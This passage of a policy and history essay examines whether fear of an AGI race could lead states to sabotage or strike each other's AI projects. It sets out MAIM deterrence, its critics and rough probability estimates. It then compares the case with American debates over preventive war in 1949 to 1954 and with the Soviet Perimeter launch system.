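American analysts have begun to discuss attacks of this sort. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends that American officials run a scenario exercise on when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. He raises strikes as something to consider if China made a surprise breakthrough, but his formal recommendation is only for the exercise. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry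 in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the report as a proposal for military strikes and says that critics widely condemned it as reckless.

CNAS also gives reasons for leaders to be less alarmed. A state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might not always work. AGI has become a higher priority for the Chinese government, but it does not guide China's AI researchers the way it guides Silicon Valley. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

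In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Because that conflict was already under way, the attacks are weak evidence of whether a state would start a conflict to stop an AI project.

### Why a bargain might fail

If attacks are dangerous, the two sides should be able to agree on a deal they both prefer to war. The usual reasoning, as the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains, is that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning a war could accept 80 percent of the expected spoils instead, and both sides would avoid the losses from fighting. Such deals can fail if each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate it, or if one side cannot commit to keeping the deal later.

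AI could cause both problems, because a laboratory's progress is partly secret and a state that gained overwhelming power could break any promise it had made beforehand. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether the United States could reassure China by writing into its AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments. The systems would also have to block attempts to build a successor without the rule. He doubts that Washington would constrain itself that much.

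*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a gloomier result with a formal model. It treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly even though both would gain from cooperating. Suppose, using numbers that are not Root's, that each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country then gains one point by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 2 instead of 3.

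Playing such a game repeatedly can make cooperation possible, because each side can punish the other's cheating in the next round. With the numbers above, cooperation can last only if both sides see at least an even chance of another round. They have less reason to expect one if either side might win the race for good. Root finds that repeated play makes the incentives worse, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. His results are more encouraging when he adds dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI or its spread to others.

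In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, both sides always choose sabotage. The model therefore assumes the incentives that lead to sabotage, and it is not evidence that Washington and Beijing have them. If sabotage carried a serious risk of nuclear war, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether the threat is credible

Rehman and colleagues criticised MAIM the month it appeared, and Mazarr restated their objections in 2026. One is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Another is that progress towards superintelligence has no obvious threshold at which to attack, and intelligence about it would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. The threat might also give states a reason to move faster, because a state that reached superintelligence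 before its rival acted could prevent the attack.

Other critics focus on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the established conditions for successful deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to penalize anyone who crosses it. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also stresses that MAIM lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes.

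These objections have different implications for the risk of attack. A state that lacks the means to do serious damage is less likely to attack. But if nobody can tell when the danger point has arrived, a nervous government might attack too early. Rehman and colleagues fear this, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A scheme can therefore fail as a deterrent and still make attacks more likely.

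The strength of the objection about the number of targets depends on the attacker's goal. Mueller agrees that crippling the American AI sector with physical attacks would take more than a few small strikes. But an attacker trying only to delay the leading project could aim at far fewer sites. Delaney notes that computing power is still concentrated in a few places and is fairly easy to sabotage. The victim could move training underground or spread it over many locations, but this would take time and money, and its rival might use the delay to catch up.

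Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They thought capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilizing measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. They also said they had meant the nuclear analogy loosely and that the argument for MAIM did not depend on it.

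This is a fair answer to critics who mainly attack the analogy. It also changes what MAIM should be compared with, because the alternative may be unregulated sabotage, which could be worse. But the reply assumes that states will not stay passive, and the historical evidence for this is mixed. States have sometimes attacked nuclear programmes, but the preventive war Russell discussed never happened.

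### One estimate of the odds

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims and gives a rough probability for each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads in AI and China has to decide whether to attack.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70 percent |
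| If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | About 60 percent |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60 percent |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM restrains AI development. The first two claims matter more for whether a threatened state would attack, and their product is 42 percent. That figure leaves out attacks that fail or cause shorter delays. It also assumes that the United States keeps racing, although the threat alone might persuade it to stop.

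All three numbers are personal judgments. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the final figure from 25 to 15 percent, and raising each by ten points increases it to 39 percent.

Delaney bases the first claim on the possibility that AI will take over AI research and quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. China's spies could follow American progress closely. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than influential Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence, and predicting the effects of a new technology is much harder than stealing its plans. He also accepts that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralize a nuclear arsenal, and that dozens of warheads might remain ready to retaliate. If Chinese leaders agreed, they would have less reason to expect defeat.

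The second claim depends on how far China would escalate. Delaney lists options ranging from cyberattacks and hired saboteurs, through assassinating researchers and missile strikes, to high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. China also seems unable to use its long-range missiles for a conventional strike that American commanders could recognize as non-nuclear. A missile strike on a data centre might therefore look like the start of a nuclear attack.

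The lack of a red line worries him less than it worries other critics. A government can add computing power gradually, so that no single step towards superintelligence seems to justify an attack. But ambiguous threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and is probably more cautious as a result. China could also begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the danger and leave time to negotiate.

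On the third claim, Delaney expects the American public to care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. A deal would be easier if China agreed to slow its own AI projects too. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, or they might be unwilling to look weak. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete.

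MAIM conflicts with proposals to protect the AI sector, including Mazarr's. A supporter of MAIM would avoid giving data centres the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor the work inside and stop it by hacking. Mazarr instead recommends strong defences against both hacking and physical attack. Such defences could deter attacks altogether, but if they stopped only hacking, a frightened rival would have to accept the danger or consider a more violent attack.

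## The United States, 1949 to 1954: preventive war proposed and rejected

Between 1949 and 1954, some people inside the American government supported the preventive war that Bertrand Russell had contemplated. A navy secretary and an air force general argued for it openly, and a military study group raised it in secret. The United States was still well ahead of the Soviet Union, so it rejected preventive war at a time when an attack looked promising.

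### The shrinking advantage

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, when American intelligence analysts still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Officials then had to work out how soon Soviet bombers could devastate the United States.

| End of year | American bombs | Soviet bombs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
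| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

The American figures are official counts that the government later declassified. Researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, estimated the Soviet figures decades afterwards.

The United States was losing its near-immunity from attack, and building more bombs would not restore it. In 1949 the Soviet Union could do almost nothing to American cities, but by 1954 it had 150 bombs, enough to destroy many of them. Over the same period the American lead grew every year, from 169 bombs to 1,553, and the ratio of American to Soviet bombs stopped falling after 1953, when it was about 10 to 1. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in a 1988–89 article, called American nuclear superiority in these years a "wasting asset".

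Officials at the time had to estimate the size of the Soviet arsenal, and they did so well. The CIA's 1950 *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* projected that the Soviet Union would have 100 bombs during 1953 and 200 sometime between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. The American military services thought that 10 to 50 bombs on well-chosen targets would delay or reduce American retaliation, and that about 200 might knock the United States out of a war.

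The CIA's analysts treated that last figure with caution. Nobody had yet made a realistic estimate of how many bombs the Soviet air force could deliver, and its best bomber was a copy of the American B-29, a Second World War design. The analysts also thought Soviet leaders would not attack unless they were virtually certain of achieving surprise and preventing retaliation. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, the army, the navy and the air force dissented from the CIA's estimate and disagreed with one another.

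Trachtenberg argues that worry about the shifting balance ran through American policy until late 1954, and that preventive-war thinking was far more widespread than historians had recognised. He also argues that the balance affected how boldly the government acted. In the winter of 1950–51, with rearmament barely under way, officials tried hard to keep the Korean War from spreading. By 1953 the United States had many more bombs and bombers, and officials were more willing to threaten escalation.

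This claim concerns what officials feared and discussed, and it does not establish how close any president came to ordering an attack. Much depends on which kinds of statements one counts, because the documents include open calls for war, proposals for pre-emption, plans to bully Moscow while there was still time, and private musings.

### Calls for war in 1950

Even before the Soviet Union had a bomb, some American officers wanted to be able to strike first. In 1947, the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll argued that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). It wanted new laws that would redefine aggression and make it the president's duty to order an atomic strike to prevent one by an enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, marked these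 passages for President Truman's attention and did not argue against them.

Gentile treats this as preventive war, although a law that let the president strike an enemy about to attack would have authorized pre-emption. It was hard to decide when an attack had begun. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, had suggested that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to eventually destroy America. By that definition, the Soviet bomber programme was already an attack, and a preventive war would have counted as self-defence.

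The argument became public in the summer of 1950, after North Korea invaded South Korea. On 25 August Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, told an audience at the Boston Navy Yard that Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He said this would make them the first "aggressors for peace". The State Department promptly disowned the speech. Truman kept Matthews in his post until the following year and then made him ambassador to Ireland.

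A few days after the speech, Hanson Baldwin, the military correspondent of the *New York Times*, reported that Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson had been promoting the same doctrine in private conversations. Baldwin's report was second-hand, but if it was right, the idea had a supporter much closer to the president than Matthews. Other journalism of the period is harder to classify. During the Korean War, *Life* magazine argued that a president would someday have to take a fighting stand against communism in Asia, and that it would be better to do so today than tomorrow. This is the preventive argument about timing, but *Life* applied it to a wider war in Asia and did not mention an atomic attack on Moscow.

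Anderson was the most explicit. By 1950 he was commandant of the Air War College, where he had been lecturing since 1947 that the only defence against strategic bombing was to destroy the enemy's capacity for it. He told a newspaper reporter that, given the order, he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week, and that he thought he could explain the decision to Christ. The air force had tolerated similar reasoning in his lectures for three years, but General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, suspended him at the start of September. According to Gentile, this was because Anderson had openly challenged the official policy of containing the Soviet Union and had frightened the public.

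On 1 September Truman said in a national broadcast that Americans did not believe in aggressive or preventive war, which he called a weapon of dictators. In his memoirs he wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". But in a private note in January 1952, frustrated by the stalemate in Korea, he imagined something close to preventive war. He described giving Moscow a ten-day ultimatum and listed the Soviet and Chinese cities that an all-out war would eliminate. He never sent the ultimatum.

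### Speculation and pressure under Eisenhower

The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953. On 8 September, Dwight Eisenhower, who had succeeded Truman in January, sent a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. In its best-known passage, Eisenhower feared that if the United States had to stay ready, constantly and indefinitely, to inflict greater losses than an enemy could inflict on it, the expense would eventually drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. Its leaders would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment".

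This is the plainest statement of the preventive motive by any American president, but Eisenhower was speculating about a question that might arise if deterrence became unbearably expensive. He did not propose a date or ask for a plan.

He said something similar two weeks later, without mentioning starting a war, at a meeting of the National Security Council (1953), the president's committee for foreign and defence policy. He told his colleagues that nobody had found a way to meet the Soviet threat without ever tighter controls on the economy and on people's freedom. He did not want to turn the country into a "garrison state" to save it. Eisenhower saw an endless programme of protection as one of the dangers, and this gave him a reason to think about alternatives.

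Military planners went further. An air force study of August 1953, *The Coming National Crisis*, warned that the country would soon have to either trust its future to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians" or prepare for decisions that might involve general war. In May 1954 an advance study group working for the Joint Chiefs briefed Eisenhower on options that included "deliberately precipitating war with the USSR in the near future", before Soviet thermonuclear weapons could seriously threaten the United States. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to every principle on which the nation was founded.

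The study group's paper came closer to official advocacy of preventive war than anything else in these years, because the president heard it as advice from a military staff. But the group only proposed considering war, and the Joint Chiefs did not adopt the idea. In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) sent the secretary of defense a memorandum that said they expected the Soviet Union to neutralize American atomic superiority late in the period from fiscal year 1956 to 1959. They recommended that the United States and its allies settle on their demands and press them hard before then. They also wanted to stop negotiating on disarmament and other world issues until the Soviet Union had shown a change in attitude, for instance by releasing its satellites in Eastern Europe or withdrawing its forces behind its own borders.

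The chiefs were applying the reasoning of preventive war to diplomacy, though they did not ask for an attack. They had a declining advantage and a deadline, and they thought the Soviet Union would concede nothing important unless refusal put its regime at grave risk. But Moscow was very unlikely to give up Eastern Europe voluntarily, and if it defied the American threats, the United States would have had to back down or carry them out.

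Eisenhower told reporters on 11 August 1954 that a preventive war was "an impossibility today", because a war that left cities in ruins would simply be war, not preventive war. He added that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed one. In December, Dulles answered the Joint Chiefs' case for aggressive pressure on the Soviet bloc. He told the National Security Council that such pressure might break up the bloc but would almost certainly break up the Western alliance first. Even if it worked, he said, the Soviet Union would still have its nuclear weapons.

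### Why they refused

In 1949 the air force could not promise that an atomic attack would win the war. Gentile summarises the findings of a committee under General Hubert Harmon, which examined a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities and reported that May, three months before the Soviet test. The committee expected the bombing to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but did not expect the Soviet people to give up. It thought the attack might unite them behind their government and make them more willing to fight. It estimated that up to 2.7 million people would die and that the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe. The main benefit would be speed, since nothing else could seriously damage the Soviet war economy so quickly.

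The same doubts reappear in the National Security Council's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950), better known as NSC-68. Truman ordered this policy review on the day he approved work on the hydrogen bomb. NSC-68 considered war as one of four courses, along with carrying on as before, retreating into isolation, and rapidly building up Western strength. The State and Defense Department officials who wrote it, led by Paul Nitze, said the case for war assumed an attack strong enough to gain a decisive advantage. They judged that an atomic attack alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia.

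This objection weakened over time. MacKenzie's *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion* describes a briefing that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, gave to visiting officers in March 1954. Its charts showed 735 bombers reaching the Soviet early-warning screen at the same time from many directions, then destroying airfields and cities as they flew on. A navy captain who attended had the impression that almost all of Russia would be a smoking, radiating ruin within two hours.

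By then, however, the Soviet Union could hit back much harder. Guidelines from August 1954 compare two sets of intelligence estimates (National Security Council, 1954). In 1953, analysts had expected the combined explosive power of the Soviet stockpile to reach 25 megatons in 1957. A year later, they thought it had already reached 25 megatons and expected at least 172 by 1959.

Levy's two conditions for a tempting preventive war, good odds of winning and low expected losses, were hard to meet together. In 1949 and 1950 the expected losses at home were low, but so was the chance of a quick victory. By 1954 the air force could probably have wrecked the Soviet Union within days, but dozens of Soviet bombs might have reached the United States or its allies. The United States may have come closest to meeting both conditions around 1952, when it had about 841 bombs and the Soviet Union about 50.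 But American forces were then tied down in Korea, and the jet bombers that would make up most of the 1954 force were only beginning to reach squadrons.

Western Europe was vulnerable to Soviet invasion throughout this period. Gentile notes that early postwar studies predicted the Soviet army would easily overrun large parts of it. By 1948 American and British planners hoped to make a fighting retreat and hold a line at the Rhine. A war to protect the United States from future attack would therefore have begun by sacrificing many of the people the country had promised to defend. American bombers also relied on bases in allied countries, and no allied government was likely to lend its airfields for a war that would bring the Soviet army or Soviet bombs onto its territory.

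Preventive war also raised the question of what to do with a defeated Soviet Union. Nitze's group saw the conflict as partly one of ideas and argued that military victory "would only partially and perhaps only temporarily" settle it. The group warned that totalitarian rule might soon return and that trying to subjugate the Russians would unite them behind the regime. Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies that occupied western Germany, told the National Security Council in July 1953 that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers to imagine winning and then being left with a vast area from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without government or communications and full of starvation and disaster.

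Moral objections appear in nearly all the documents. NSC-68 called force a last resort for a free society. It said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that the shock of responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". In *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, a University of Maryland scholar concluded that a strong aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly.

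That ranking is hard to verify. The people who cited morality usually cited practical consequences in the same passage, such as losing public support at home and allies abroad. They also planned to destroy Soviet cities if war came, so they were troubled more by responsibility for starting the war than by the killing itself. Ridgway's protest is perhaps better evidence of sincere conviction, since he made it in a secret memorandum to other officers. But he led the army, which stood to lose money and influence under any strategy built around bombers.

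### The rejection in writing

In December 1954 the planning staff of the National Security Council (1954) drafted a new statement of basic security policy, NSC 5440. It stated that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war" and anything meant to provoke a war. That sentence formally settled the matter, and it remained in the final version, NSC 5501, which Eisenhower approved in January 1955, and in the 1956 revision.

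In the draft, the planners saw only two ways to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, an agreement or large-scale military action. They thought an agreement very unlikely, and they ruled out starting such action because it was unacceptable to the United States and its major allies. So they accepted that within about five years the Soviet Union would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow.

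A longer justification appears in square brackets, which marked wording the planners had not yet agreed on. Its supporters argued that provocative acts could lose the government the public support it would need in a real war. They added that Soviet leaders who thought the United States was bent on aggression might feel they had no choice but to launch a pre-emptive attack.

The planners thought the United States could live with a powerful Soviet arsenal if it protected its own forces, because it could then inflict equal or greater damage in return. They therefore wrote that American retaliatory power must stay secure from a "Soviet knockout blow, even by surprise". They thought war might still come through miscalculation, or through a technological breakthrough that convinced Soviet leaders they could destroy the United States and escape serious retaliation. In this document, protection and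 the rejection of preventive war depend on each other, because waiting would be far more dangerous if American bombers could not survive a surprise attack.

### What the United States bought

The first response was the hydrogen bomb programme, which Truman approved in January 1950, mainly because his advisers feared what would happen if the Soviet Union had such a weapon and the United States did not. American scientists tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952. Hydrogen bombs meant that even a few surviving bombers could do enormous damage, though they did nothing to protect the existing arsenal.

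Large-scale rearmament began with the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 Truman doubted that the country needed all the forces his officials wanted, but he changed his mind when China entered the war that November. Defence spending rose from about $12 billion in fiscal 1950 to $43 billion in fiscal 1953, and the air force grew from 48 wings to 98. Much of the money went to Korea and to conventional forces. Watson (1998), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1953–1954*, describes Eisenhower's subsequent "New Look" as a policy that favoured atomic striking power over balanced conventional forces, partly to save money. The Strategic Air Command had about a dozen B-47 jet bombers at the end of 1951 and nearly 800 three years later.

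In September 1953 officials argued at length about continental defence, the most obviously protective purchase. The programme before the National Security Council included more interceptor squadrons and a radar line across southern Canada with extensions out to sea. Eisenhower doubted that fighters could stop modern bombers, citing a recent test near Seattle in which a new American B-52 had easily outrun an F-86 fighter. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that the radar crews would stay alert. He guessed that crews who started at 80 percent efficiency might fall to 30 percent after a long spell in northern Canada with no enemy aircraft to find.

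Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, reminded the meeting that no programme could defend the country completely. According to the National Security Council record, one official wanted early warning chiefly because it would help industrial mobilization, and others worried about newspaper columnists who accused the government of neglecting the problem. The participants were thinking mostly about protecting the country and its economy. Early warning also gives bombers time to take off before bombs hit their runways, a use that became more important later.

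The National Security Council was more direct about the bombers in its guidelines of August 1954. It told the government to take all practicable measures to protect its retaliatory forces against any foreseeable Soviet attack, and to speed up continental defence, since analysts expected the Soviet Union to be highly capable of strategic attack by July 1957. It also warned that many overseas bases might be useless in a general war, either because the enemy would destroy them at once or because atomic threats would intimidate the host governments.

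Albert Wohlstetter and three RAND colleagues had been making a similar argument about those bases to air force officers since 1952, and RAND issued their full study in 1954. The Strategic Air Command planned to send most of its medium bombers overseas in wartime and fly its missions from there. Bases near the Soviet Union were closer to the targets but also easier for Soviet bombers to reach. The RAND team calculated that about 120 Soviet bombs, each two to three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 force on those bases.

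The team compared several arrangements. Very long-range bombers could operate entirely from the United States but were expensive. Refuelling shorter-range bombers in the air throughout the mission required a costly fleet of tankers. The team recommended keeping the bombers at home and using overseas bases only for brief refuelling stops. An enemy would then find few bombers on the ground at any one overseas base, and the system would destroy more targets for the same money. The air force accepted the main idea in late 1953, before the full study appeared.

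In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Eisenhower a report he had requested the year before on the danger of surprise attack. The panel recommended spreading bombers over more bases, getting them into the air faster, extending the radar network northwards and developing ballistic missiles, including some that ships could carry. Engineers finished the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic, in 1957. That October the Strategic Air Command began keeping some bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes.

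### How much of this was protection

Survivability investment includes multiplying weapons, but whether a larger bomber force qualifies depends on where the bombers are based. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 bombers are spread evenly over 25 bases, and that one Soviet bomb has an 80 percent chance of destroying everything on a base. An attack with 25 bombs, each aimed at a different base, would leave about 200 bombers. If the air force bought another 1,000 bombers and parked them on the same bases, the same attack would leave about 400. If it instead spread the original 1,000 over 100 bases, the attack would leave about 800, because 75 bases would escape.

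For most of the period the United States took the first approach. It bought bombers quickly but began seriously to disperse them only after 1954, so in practice protection lagged several years behind offensive power. In 1957 Robert Sprague, an industrialist advising Eisenhower on defence, asked to see a Strategic Air Command alert and found that no bomber could have taken off with its weapons in the time a Soviet attack would have allowed.

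A larger force still gave some insurance. If only 5 percent of the 1954 stockpile had survived and reached its targets, about 85 bombs would have fallen on the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union also had few bombers that could reach the United States and return, so it remained far from able to carry out the 200-bomb attack that worried the services in 1950. The American build-up of 1950 to 1954 is probably best described as an attempt to stay far ahead. Wohlstetter, Killian and the policy papers of 1954 added protection to that aim once it became clear that being ahead was not enough. The government clearly armed itself and waited rather than starting a war.

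The United States also planned to strike first in a crisis, which complicates the claim that it was hedging. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs gave the highest priority among atomic targets to those that affected the Soviet ability to deliver atomic bombs. Planners called this mission "blunting", an early form of counterforce. Attacks on airfields are most effective before the enemy's bombers have taken off. NSC-68 also recognized the advantage of striking first. It ruled out preventive war but made an exception for an attack that was under way or imminent, and recommended that American forces hit back, if possible before the attack landed.

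General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, took the same position at the briefing in March 1954. A visiting officer asked how his plans fitted with a policy of never striking first. LeMay replied that he was not advocating preventive war, but that if the country were pushed far enough into a corner, it would not hesitate to strike first. Sprague later recalled that in 1957 LeMay was not worried that his bombers were unready, because he expected to see Soviet forces assembling and to destroy them before they took off. Such a strike would have been pre-emption, and it would have depended on LeMay reading the warning signs correctly.

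Eisenhower wanted to keep the option of first use as well. A White House (1954) memorandum of 8 December records his view that American forces could stay in Europe only if the United States remained free to use atomic weapons first when those forces were under threat. That same month, his planning staff completed the draft that rejected preventive war. The two positions are consistent, since first use in response to an immediate threat is not preventive war.

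## The Soviet Union, 1974 to 1985: Perimeter and the Pershing II missile

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, and an American attack was unlikely to destroy them all. The greater danger was decapitation, an attack that would kill Soviet leaders or cut their communications before they could order a launch. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a backup system for sending the launch order, in case that happened.

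The dates don't fit the usual account that the Soviet Union built Perimeter in response to Pershing II, an American missile based in West Germany that might have been able to hit the Kremlin within minutes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Work on Perimeter begins |
| 1975 | American officials discuss a replacement for the older, shorter-range Pershing 1a |
| August 1976 | The first unit of SS-20s, mobile Soviet missiles aimed mainly at Europe, goes on duty |
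| December 1979 | NATO decides to deploy Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles |
| Late 1983 | The first Pershing IIs reach West Germany |
| 1984 | The Soviet Union tests Perimeter |
| 1985 | Perimeter enters service |

The Perimeter dates come mostly from the journalist David Hoffman, whose 2009 book *The Dead Hand* is the fullest account of the system. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* takes 1974, 1984 and 1985 from it. A 2012 column in West Hawaii Today about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected the system, also gives 1985. But Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry. The one-year gap might only reflect the difference between starting to use a system and formally accepting it.

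Pershing II may have made work on Perimeter more urgent after NATO decided in 1979 to deploy the missile, but it cannot explain why the work began in 1974. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) reports interviews that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, held with Soviet officers and weapons designers in the early 1990s. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, told the interviewers that by 1977, two years before NATO's decision, his side had developed a system that could order missile launches.

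A Soviet dispute of the late 1960s offers a better explanation. Rival missile designers wanted different nuclear strategies, and the government set up a commission to choose between them. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the commission recommended a "deep second strike", meaning retaliation only after the attack was over. That required missiles in hardened silos and a command system that would still work under nuclear attack. A state that plans to retaliate only after an attack has to worry about decapitation, wherever the attacking missiles are based.

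The Soviet Union was also copying the United States, which already had the Emergency Rocket Communications System. That system used a radio transmitter on a Minuteman missile to broadcast launch orders in flight. General Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the General Staff's secret manual on strategy, told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union built the same type of system after the Americans had one.

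### What Pershing II threatened

The Pershing 1a had a range of about 400 miles and was too inaccurate to destroy hardened targets. Its successor, the Pershing II, could steer its warhead during descent. *Dangerously Straining the System* (Maloney, 2015) describes its accuracy as "measured in feet". Its designers had underground command bunkers in mind as targets from the start and planned a warhead that would burrow into the earth before exploding. The Carter administration cancelled that warhead, but the missile kept a standard nuclear warhead with a yield of up to 80 kilotons.

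Whether the Pershing II could reach Moscow is still in dispute. The American government gave its range as about 1,800 kilometres and denied that it could reach Moscow. Soviet officials put the range at about 2,500 kilometres. Maloney, relying on an engineer who worked on the programme, reports that an American review in 1978 favoured a range of 1,850 kilometres (1,150 miles) because it would put Moscow at risk.

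The main Pershing II bases, in south-western Germany, were a little over 2,000 kilometres from Moscow, so missiles fired from there would have fallen just short if the American figures for their range were right. But the launchers were mobile, and in a war they could have moved to the eastern edge of West Germany, about 1,800 kilometres from Moscow and perhaps just within range. A cautious Soviet planner would have had to assume that the missiles could reach Moscow.

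Writers often put the flight time to Moscow at six minutes, as Beudot does. That is probably too short. If we ignore the curve of the earth, a ballistic missile flying as far as it can takes about

t = √(2R/g)

where R is the range and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,800 kilometres this gives about ten minutes. A flatter path would be quicker but would cut the range, and the missile had no range to spare.

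According to Korobushin, the Soviet Union expected its satellites to detect missiles launched from the United States about 30 minutes before impact, and its radar to confirm the attack about 14 minutes before impact. If the leaders then took ten minutes to decide, the order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles took a minute to prepare, nearly three minutes would remain. A Pershing II attack on Moscow would have struck before the leaders could finish a ten-minute decision.

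The missile posed far less danger to the Soviet arsenal. NATO planned to deploy 108 Pershing IIs with one warhead each, and in 1985 the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Even if every Pershing II had destroyed a launcher, more than 90 percent would have been left. Vitalii Kataev, a defence official in the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines and colleagues that Pershing II could not reach most Soviet missiles, so its only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. He also feared that in a European war NATO would have to fire the missiles early, before advancing Soviet troops could capture them.

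Other American weapons threatened the arsenal itself. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile, which Danilevich said greatly unsettled the General Staff. Podvig thinks American missiles were too inaccurate for a disarming strike in that decade. By the early 1980s, the United States was fitting its Minuteman missiles with better guidance and developing two more accurate weapons, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident II. Trident II did not enter service until 1990, but Soviet planners could see that American missiles were becoming more accurate. Pershing II would have been most dangerous at the start of a larger attack, killing Soviet leaders while slower missiles flew towards the silos.

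### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter gave officers in a protected bunker a way to send the launch order if everyone above them was dead. The accounts by Podvig and Hoffman agree on the main steps:

1. The top leaders activate the system in advance, either in a crisis or after a warning of attack. Podvig calls this the preliminary command. In peacetime the launch equipment physically cannot carry out an order, and the preliminary command makes it able to. It also authorizes a reserve command post to act under certain conditions.
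2. Duty officers take their places in a deep bunker shaped like a concrete ball, known in Russian as a *sharik*. Beudot puts the crew at three.
3. Sensors register signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shaking ground, flashes of light, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
4. The crew tries to reach the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff. If anyone there answers, the decision stays with them.
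5. If the leaders have activated the system, nuclear explosions have occurred and all contact is lost, the crew can launch the command rockets.
6. These rockets carry radio transmitters in place of warheads. As they fly across the country they broadcast launch orders directly to the missiles still in their silos, and those missiles take off.

The command rockets were modified intercontinental missiles, and they had to survive the attack too. Korobushin said their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice what he claimed for ordinary Soviet silos.

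Perimeter did not save any missiles from destruction. It made the survivors more likely to be usable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 140 missiles survive an attack and there is only a 10 percent chance that the normal command system can still send the order. The attacker then has a 90 percent chance of facing no retaliation at all. If a separate backup works 80 percent of the time, the chance that at least one order gets through rises to

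1 − (0.9 × 0.2) = 82 percent

This holds only if the two systems fail independently, so it mattered that the rockets used different equipment and were in different places from the ordinary network.

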